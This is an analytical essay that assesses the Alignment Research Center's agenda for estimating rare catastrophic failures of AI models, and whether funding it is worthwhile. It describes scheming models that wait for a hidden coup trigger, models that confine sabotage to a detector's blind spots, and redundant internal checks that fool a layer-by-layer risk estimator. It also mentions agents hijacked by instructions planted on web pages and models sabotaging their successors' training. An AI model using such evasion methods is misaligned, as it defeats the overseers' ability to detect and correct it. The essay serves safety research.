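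Random sampling, hybrid estimators and red teams all fail on this trigger because they need an input that nobody can produce. The best practical protection may be to monitor the model in use. A monitor can respond when the coup attempt begins without having predicted the trigger, provided it recognises the attempt in time to stop it.

### Knowing as much as the model knows

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) usually answers such problems by saying that an estimate has to reflect the information the model has, but doesn't have to be accurate in absolute terms. ARC hopes to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system". A model whose trigger is the factors of RSA-2048 presumably assigns a substantial probability to someone finding them. An estimator with the same information would do the same, so its estimate of the failure's probability would no longer be tiny.

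Matolcsi tests this standard by asking how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random dictionary words, to write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". He thinks nobody could estimate this reliably, because the text could reach that ending by so many different unlikely routes. ARC can reply that a rough estimate is enough if the model has no better one, but this requires a clear definition of what the model "knows".

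It could mean the probabilities that training has built into the weights, whether or not the model ever uses them in its reasoning. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what this meant for the ChatGPT question. Or it could mean the probability that a scheming model assigns to its coup signal when it plans. This is clearer, but someone would then have to extract a belief that the model would try to hide. ARC calls that problem eliciting latent knowledge, and low-probability estimation was supposed to help solve it, so Matolcsi argues that the reasoning is circular. He also doesn't see how passing distributions through the network would help find a belief that appears in one particular episode of planning.

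ARC's best reply defines knowledge by how the model acquired it. Training selected the weights, so a process that used no more compute than training had access to all the information that went into them. ARC's "train and explain" scheme is meant to capture that information during training, and Winer calls the result an "epistemically competitive" overseer. Christiano's version is more measurable. The model learns about the world by reducing its loss, so if ARC learned every fact about the environment needed to predict the loss, it should know at least as much about the environment as the model could have learned.

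This gives a fairly clear meaning to knowledge that training put into the weights, but it helps less with conclusions a model reaches later. A model might combine facts about chip prices and algorithms to work out when someone will factor RSA-2048, even if it never needed that date in training. ARC could have the same facts and still miss the conclusion, unless the estimator also worked through the model's reasoning.

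Developers who rely on samples or red teams face the same danger, since they choose test inputs based on what they know. If a model could predict its future use better than its developers can, it could wait for situations they hadn't thought to test.

### A detector that the model can fool

A clean estimate is worth little if the catastrophe detector can't recognise the catastrophe. Suppose that the detector catches a real catastrophe with probability d and raises false alarms at a rate f. If p is now the true catastrophe rate, then for small rates the estimator measures approximately

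dp + f.

The detector can be useful even if it rarely catches an attempt. If a deceptive model attempts a catastrophe on one input in a million and the detector catches one attempt in a million, the first term is 10⁻¹². A good enough estimator could still distinguish this model from a benign one, as long as false alarms were much rarer than that. The Alignment Research Center makes the same argument about an AI system that guards a diamond. A thief who tampers with the cameras might be caught only one time in a trillion, but training could still use that chance to teach the system to protect the cameras.

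The argument fails if d is zero for some kinds of catastrophe and the model knows which ones. The model could then limit itself to sabotage that the detector never recognises, and the estimate would correctly show no risk of detection.

ARC's planned solution is a second detector, A. It returns 1 when the first detector, C, gives a clean verdict for an unusual reason, for example because the model chose an action to look harmless. Developers would then train the model to minimise the average of

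max{C(M(x)), A(x)}.

This requires a C that the model can fool only by deliberately working out how, so that its reasoning shows signs of the deception. But A would have to detect mechanistic anomalies, which ARC has not yet managed to define precisely.

Christiano suggests instead estimating how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. He expects this probability to spike when a model starts trying to take over. A successful takeover might leave nothing for investigators to notice, so he would also estimate what they would find if they shut down all the AI systems at the most damning moment. He thinks such estimates would provide most of what ARC wants, but calls the approach "still far from bulletproof".

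Every rival method also needs a way to recognise a catastrophe, so a blind spot in the detector harms them all. ARC's approach does have an advantage when d is tiny but above zero, because random sampling can't measure a rate of 10⁻¹².

### Gaming the estimate

Training a model to lower its estimated risk can exploit any systematic error in the estimator, reducing the estimate without reducing the risk. The Alignment Research Center describes one such error. Let h be a complicated function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. The first layer of a network calculates h(x) and passes it on together with x. The second layer calculates h(x) again and returns 1 if the two values agree, which they always do. An estimator that summarises one layer at a time doesn't retain how the first value was calculated, so it treats the two values as independent coin flips and estimates an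 average output of 0.5, when the true average is 1.

A model could repeat this check with 40 different functions and misbehave only if all 40 pairs agree. It would always misbehave, but its estimated probability of misbehaving would be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Ordinary testing would catch this model at once. But if it also required a trigger that appears in one input in 10 million, 10,000 random tests would miss the failure 99.9% of the time, and the estimate would fall to about 10⁻¹⁹.

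The model wouldn't have to plan any of this. If redundant checks lower the estimate, training will favour them whenever they appear. They might also appear for other reasons. For example, a model that waits for 2032 has reason to check many separate signs of the date, which would all be present together that year. An estimator that treated the signs as independent would badly underestimate the risk. ARC's remedy is to describe the whole network at once, so that the estimator can detect when two layers do the same calculation.

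A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked Christiano why a model that games behavioural tests wouldn't learn to game the explanation too. He replied that behavioural training can't distinguish between two models that act alike on the training inputs, even if they would act differently on other inputs, but a mechanistic loss can penalise the reasoning that would lead to the difference. He added that ARC would analyse any proposed algorithm by assuming that a scheming model was trying to get a low loss. This is the right test, but ARC doesn't yet have an algorithm for large trained models that it could test this way.

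Developers can game the rival measures too, even without meaning to. A model trained on a red team's discoveries may learn to recognise that team's style. Random sampling is harder to game, because fresh inputs drawn after training give an unbiased estimate for their distribution. No similar check exists for a mechanistic estimate of 10⁻¹². Training against that estimate is safe only if both the estimator and the detector stay accurate under training, whereas training on a monitor's outputs requires this only of the monitor.

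### Agents that use outside tools

An agent's behaviour also depends on things outside its weights. If it uses a calculator, an explanation of its success has to include why the calculator's answers can be relied on, namely that they are correct. If it searches the web or talks to people, the explanation needs facts about web pages or human nature. Matolcsi never understood how ARC could insist on explaining an agent's real success while including only what the model knows about the world.

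Christiano answers that the explanation should cover the real success. A Python interpreter is purely computational, so ARC expects to explain how a network works with one. Learned models would supply other facts about the environment, as they would for user requests. The estimate would then be only as good as the learned model of the web, and an attacker can change the web overnight. If an agent misbehaves whenever it reads a page with a certain instruction, its failure probability may be zero until someone publishes such a page. A developer would learn more by asking how often the agent fails given that it reads one, which is another use for "an input that contains X".

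Delegation is harder to handle. The only short explanation for the food on a shop's shelves is that the staff are competent and want to keep the shelves full. Explaining an agent that hires people or builds another AI system will need similar appeals to competence and goals. But if an agent's job is to make sure the cameras in a vault show a diamond, and ARC accepts "it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" as an explanation of the agent itself, the estimator can't distinguish guarding the diamond from tampering with the cameras. Matolcsi never found out which explanations of this kind ARC would accept.

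Christiano agrees that this is dangerous. He says that if an AI system builds a successor, both the developers and the first system will be unsure whether the successor is aligned. ARC would offer its methods to automated researchers as it does to human ones, but it doesn't promise that every later system will be safe. Winer hopes to count indirect routes to catastrophe, such as a model that sabotages its successor's training, but the estimator would then have to predict the behaviour of a network that doesn't exist yet.

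Ordinary testing handles tools better, because a developer can run the agent with a real calculator or search engine without explaining how either works. It has no such advantage with successors, because nobody can run a system that the agent hasn't built yet.

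## Whether a bet its backers expect to lose is worth funding

Christiano knows that much of ARC's plan is still missing, and in *Returning to ARC* he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, do the same for models that learned from real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. Christiano argues that the attempt is worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that by takeover Christiano means a world where AI systems are in control and one person could no more stop them than stop the US military.

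### What the numbers imply

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce takeover risk by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk. A simple formula shows what it depends on:

gain = P × c × L + s.

P is the chance that ARC succeeds, and L is the number of percentage points by which success would reduce the risk. c is the share of successes that depend on ARC doing the work now, since other people might otherwise have solved the problem in time. s is the gain from what Christiano calls "smaller paths to impact".

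Suppose the smaller paths contribute nothing (s = 0) and no success would have happened without ARC (c = 1). For a 10% chance of success to yield a gain of 0.4 points, success would have to remove 4 points, a fifth of the total risk. If the smaller paths instead account for 0.1 of the 0.4 points (s = 0.1), and half of the successes would have happened without ARC (c = 0.5), success would have to remove 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 6 points.

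Christiano estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Suppose that they break down in 25% of futures, that half of those futures end in takeover, and that a tenth of the others do too. The total risk of takeover is then 12.5% + 7.5% = 20%, which matches his example. Reducing that risk by 4 percentage points would mean preventing about a third of the takeovers that follow a breakdown, and reducing it by 6 would mean preventing about half. Neither seems too much to expect from a method that did everything ARC hopes, provided that developers used it.

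The chance of success is much harder to pin down. David Matolcsi reports that when he worked at ARC, his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance. His own figure is about 0%, so even 1% is kinder to ARC than he is. If success removes 4 points and s is 0, the gain is:

| Chance of success | Fall in risk if every success depends on ARC | Fall in risk if half would have happened anyway |
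|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 1% | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |
| 0.1% | 0.004 points | 0.002 points |

If the bet had a 1% chance of succeeding, ARC would have one chance in 2,500 of preventing a takeover. If a takeover killed a tenth of humanity, that would save more than 300,000 lives on average. Nearly any research looks worthwhile by this measure, so it is more useful to compare the bet with other projects that could use the same people and money.

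Christiano writes that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as ARC, some of the gambles would succeed and the risk would fall a lot. Fifty projects that each removed 2% of the remaining risk would lower it from 20% to about 7%. If each had a tenth of that effect, as ARC would if its odds of success were 1%, fifty would lower it only to about 18%.

### Odds from the people placing the bet

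Researchers who think a project is hopeless tend not to join it, and those who lose confidence in it tend to leave, as Matolcsi did. The average estimate of the project's chances among ARC's staff would therefore stay fairly high even if those chances were poor. Christiano also considered many other uses of his time and picked the one that looked best to him, which creates a bias that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called the optimizer's curse in 2006. If someone compares ten equally good options using estimates with random errors, the top-ranked option will look better than it is by about one and a half times the typical error.

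The plan also depends on every one of its stages working. ARC's Winer lists four: recording structure during training, turning it into advice, estimating the risk, and training against the estimate. If the stages were independent and equally hard, a 56% chance of success at each would give overall odds of about 10%, and a 32% chance at each would give about 1%. Nobody can reliably tell 56% from 32% for a stage that has never worked on a large model, and Christiano puts the chance of just finding the explanations below 50%. But multiplying the odds this way is probably too pessimistic, because an insight that solved one stage would likely help with the others.

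Matolcsi's estimate of 0% is weak evidence about ARC's real chances, because he chose it partly to avoid a conclusion. He admits that it might sound overconfident, but says that with stakes this high, any larger number would commit him to working at ARC. He compares this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet, and a naive calculation favors handing it over however unlikely the promise is. But a 1% chance is too high to count as a Pascal's mugging, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year.

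Holden Karnofsky proposed a better way to handle speculative estimates in 2011, when he ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that donors should pull an estimate towards what is typical of similar projects, and pull it further the rougher it is. Suppose a typical safety project of ARC's size reduces takeover risk by 0.01 points, give or take a factor of ten. If Christiano's estimate of 0.4 points is also uncertain by a factor of ten, the adjusted estimate is about 0.06 points. If it is uncertain by a factor of 100, the adjusted estimate is about 0.02 points. The 0.01 figure and the uncertainty ranges are invented, but a discount of this size is roughly equivalent to cutting the odds of success from 10% to about 1%.

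In 2016, Karnofsky, by then at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the foundation was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if the expected value was high enough. Low odds are therefore no reason for a large funder to reject ARC's bet. The harder problem is that nobody can say whether the odds are 10% or 1%.

### A backup for methods that could fail together

Christiano calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan if more conventional methods break down. Most alignment research tries to influence how a model generalises from its training, to stop it doing harm, or to detect that something is wrong. He worries that each kind of work has a single point of failure. Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the training, and then every attempt to influence generalisation would fail at once. Monitoring could fail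 everywhere when people can no longer recognise a malicious action even after someone points it out. Better detection would reveal the problem but might leave developers with no good response.

More research of the same kind adds little if it fails in the same futures as existing methods. If those methods fail in 25% of futures, ten more like them leave the chance of failure at 25%, while a backup with an independent 10% chance of working reduces it to 22.5%.

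ARC's chance of success is probably at least partly linked to that of existing methods. They seem most likely to break down if AI advances very quickly, when ARC would also have the least time. If ARC had a 5% chance in the futures where they fail, the share of futures with no working method would drop only from 25% to 23.75%. ARC also relies on a catastrophe detector, as its rivals do, and on developers willing to cooperate. But its central idea does seem to address a weakness in existing methods. A model that games its training can defeat any method that rewards good behaviour, whereas ARC wants to penalise the reasoning that would lead to bad behaviour outside training.

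One commenter on the post thinks Christiano is far too generous to existing methods, because most so-called alignment work is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and no technique in use today has a chance of scaling. If so, a breakdown is much more likely than 20 to 30%, and a backup is worth more. A backup with an independent 10% chance of success would rescue 7.5% of futures if the chance of breakdown were 75%, compared with 2.5% if it were 25%.

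Christiano's main argument against working on ARC is that existing methods could work in principle, but developers will apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. He thinks this is fairly likely. In the example above, 7.5 points of the risk come from futures without a breakdown. Reducing that part by about 5% would match ARC's expected gain at 10% odds, and reducing it by about 0.5% would match the gain at 1% odds. Better monitoring, tighter security and more careful training could plausibly do that, with much less uncertainty. Christiano says that reducing this risk should be the default for a technical person.

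This is a good argument against moving a large part of the field into ARC's line of work. It is a weaker argument against employing a handful of theorists, many of whom would be less useful at improving a company's monitoring systems. Christiano is an exception, because he could do a lot to improve how developers apply existing methods. The OpenAI Foundation has put him on its board and on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, and he also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Of all the resources ARC uses, his time may be the one that could do the most good elsewhere.

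### Whether the work is still neglected

Until recently, little money went to technical alignment research of any kind. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The grants ARC received were small. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* lists one of $1.25 million over two years from Open Philanthropy in November 2022.

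Governments and AI companies have since contributed more. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that OpenAI had supplied £5.6 million and announced plans for a second round. The institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

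In July, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) awarded a much larger sum, $160 million, to a single non-profit called Resolution. Researchers from the UK institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus set it up in June 2026 to pursue a range of theoretical and experimental bets, any of which could fail. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires reports in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

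Resolution's list of promising areas includes heuristic arguments and low-probability estimation, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies, and part of the grant is for outside research. It is therefore hard to argue that donors are ignoring ambitious alignment theory. But ARC's approach employs very few people. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, while Resolution aims for 40 to 80 staff within two years. ARC has also attracted outside effort with a prize contest on random networks.

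Mechanistic interpretability, a related field that studies how neural networks work internally, has been moving away from this kind of ambition. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted its main focus from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can tackle directly, with progress measured by experiment. Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues this kind of ambitious work. But the team knew the field well, so its decision may also be evidence that such work is too hard. When few researchers work on a problem, each extra one might achieve a lot, or informed people may have looked at it and decided against it.

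Suppose that ARC's next few years cost $20 million. If it has a 10% chance of success, that money would reduce risk by an expected 0.4 points, or one point for every $50 million. To match this, Resolution would have to reduce takeover risk by 3.2 points with its $160 million, which would be a lot for any organisation. If ARC's chance is 1%, Resolution would need a reduction of only 0.32 points. Money may not be the main constraint for either organisation. Resolution writes that a shortage of experienced researchers makes it hard to spend new funding, and admits that it may compete with other groups for the same people.

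### Finding out within a year

Christiano argues that ARC is now making a specific technical bet that can be shown to be wrong. If the bet is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or during 2027 at the latest.

The bet would be cheaper to fund if ARC could learn early that it was going to fail. Suppose the project would take three years and has a 10% chance of success, and that if it is going to fail, there is a 50% chance that ARC would find out after one year. ARC would then have a 45% chance of being able to stop after the first year, which would reduce the project's expected length from 3 years to 2.1. If ARC found no reason to stop at that point, the chance of success would rise from 10% to 18%.

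For this to work, ARC has to recognise failure and act on it. The post does not say which result would show whether the bet has failed. The nearest thing to a test is Christiano's remark that explaining ARC's small AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. Matolcsi, a sceptic, has similarly said he would be extremely impressed and surprised by one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. Since both would count such a result as real progress, a funder could reasonably ask ARC to aim for one by a fixed date.

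Missing the date would be harder to interpret. ARC has been studying some of these small networks since 2024 and has changed its plans considerably in that time. Another year without an automatic method could mean that the bet is lost or that the researchers have found a better way to state the problem, and they would be under some pressure to believe the second.

Research on science funding also gives a reason not to cut projects off too soon. In 2011, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and lets them change direction, with similarly accomplished scientists on more conventional government grants. The Hughes-funded biologists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new topics. A strict one-year deadline could discourage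 such exploration. But unlike the biologists' work, ARC's has to be finished before an AI takeover. A sensible compromise would be to judge ARC after a year on whether its central claim still looks true, without expecting a usable product.

### What partial success would be worth

In a 2025 reply to Matolcsi, Hilton said he personally thought the best argument for ARC rested on an intermediate goal rather than the full plan. That goal was a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected such a framework to be useful for something, as a complete understanding of a network's internals would be, even if nobody could yet say exactly what.

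Matolcsi agreed that this would be exciting, but doubted that ARC could achieve it without first deciding which learned facts need no further explanation. He was more hopeful about accidental discoveries, and thought ARC might find something similar to sparse autoencoders, a tool from interpretability research that breaks a network's activity into simpler features.

By-products matter most if the main goal is very unlikely to be reached. If ARC's odds are 1%, the table gives a gain of 0.04 points from full success, so smaller results worth 0.05 points would be the larger part of the case for funding it. But they would be a weak reason to choose ARC over a project that aimed directly at useful tools. Matolcsi considers it inefficient to pursue a plan that is very unlikely to work in the hope of good by-products, and believes that ARC's researchers would agree.

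Some by-products could do harm. Another commenter on Christiano's post points out that a very short explanation of how an AI system does a difficult task might show developers how to build such systems much more cheaply. Christiano himself urged AI companies to pause work on better training methods until they could protect the results from thieves, in a podcast interview described in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). If ARC's explanations led to better algorithms, ARC would face the same danger and might have to keep its most useful results secret.

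### A shorter window and faster research

In November 2026, Christiano began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", Wells reports. A week later, in the podcast interview, he put the risk over the next year at about 10% and gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He has put the three-year takeover risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

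ARC's 10% chance of success depends on how much time is left. Suppose ARC assumed five years of work, with an equal chance of success in each year. The chance would then be 6% if three years were left and 2% if one were. Developers would also have to adopt a method that arrived in time, and ARC's plan may require them to train a new model from scratch.

A higher risk partly makes up for this by making success more valuable. If the risk were 50% and success still removed a fifth of it, success would be worth 10 percentage points, and 6% odds of success would give an expected gain of 0.6 points. But the 50% figure assumes that the companies do nothing to protect themselves, and such companies would be unlikely to use ARC's method, so this calculation wrongly combines the risk from careless developers with a benefit that depends on careful ones.

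The same advances that leave ARC less time could also speed up its work. Constantin reports that Christiano changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. ARC's research is largely mathematics, and an AI system has already found a counterexample to one of its conjectures. ARC is hiring someone to lead the automation of its research and secure access to models and computing power. That access may be hard to get. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold some of their best models from outside groups that lack strong security, which large organisations can more easily afford.

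The work that AI speeds up least limits how much automation can shorten the project. If the remaining work would take people ten years and AI makes four-fifths of it ten times faster, the total falls to 2.8 years, just inside a three-year window. If AI speeds up only half of the work that much, the total is 5.5 years.

Much of ARC's work suits automation well. A computer can check a proof, and anyone can compare an estimate for a small network with random sampling. But Resolution, which is betting heavily on automated research, says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems still lack the judgement of the best human researchers. ARC has been looking for a definition of "mechanistic" for years. A system that excels at proving stated theorems might make slow progress on that definition, or might raise an estimator's score with methods ARC would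 reject if it noticed them.

If AI systems will soon be good enough to do the research, ARC could also wait and let them do it. In his summary of the podcast interview, *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*, Patel (2026) writes that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution during a period of very rapid progress.

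In his earlier post, Christiano explains why he would rather not depend on this. He expects that period to be chaotic, with people occupied by immediate threats. A delay would probably last months or years rather than decades, and AI systems' conceptual work might still be "slop" that looks good without being right. People might also be unable to judge an AI system's solution quickly enough if it came from an area nobody had explored. Preparing now would give them problems they already understood and ways to check the answers.

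This is a reasonable case for starting early, but it changes what ARC should do first. Turning its vague requirements into precise problems would be useful even if AI systems later solved all those problems. A year of work on proofs that a model could produce in a week in 2027 would add much less, because those results would have arrived without ARC.
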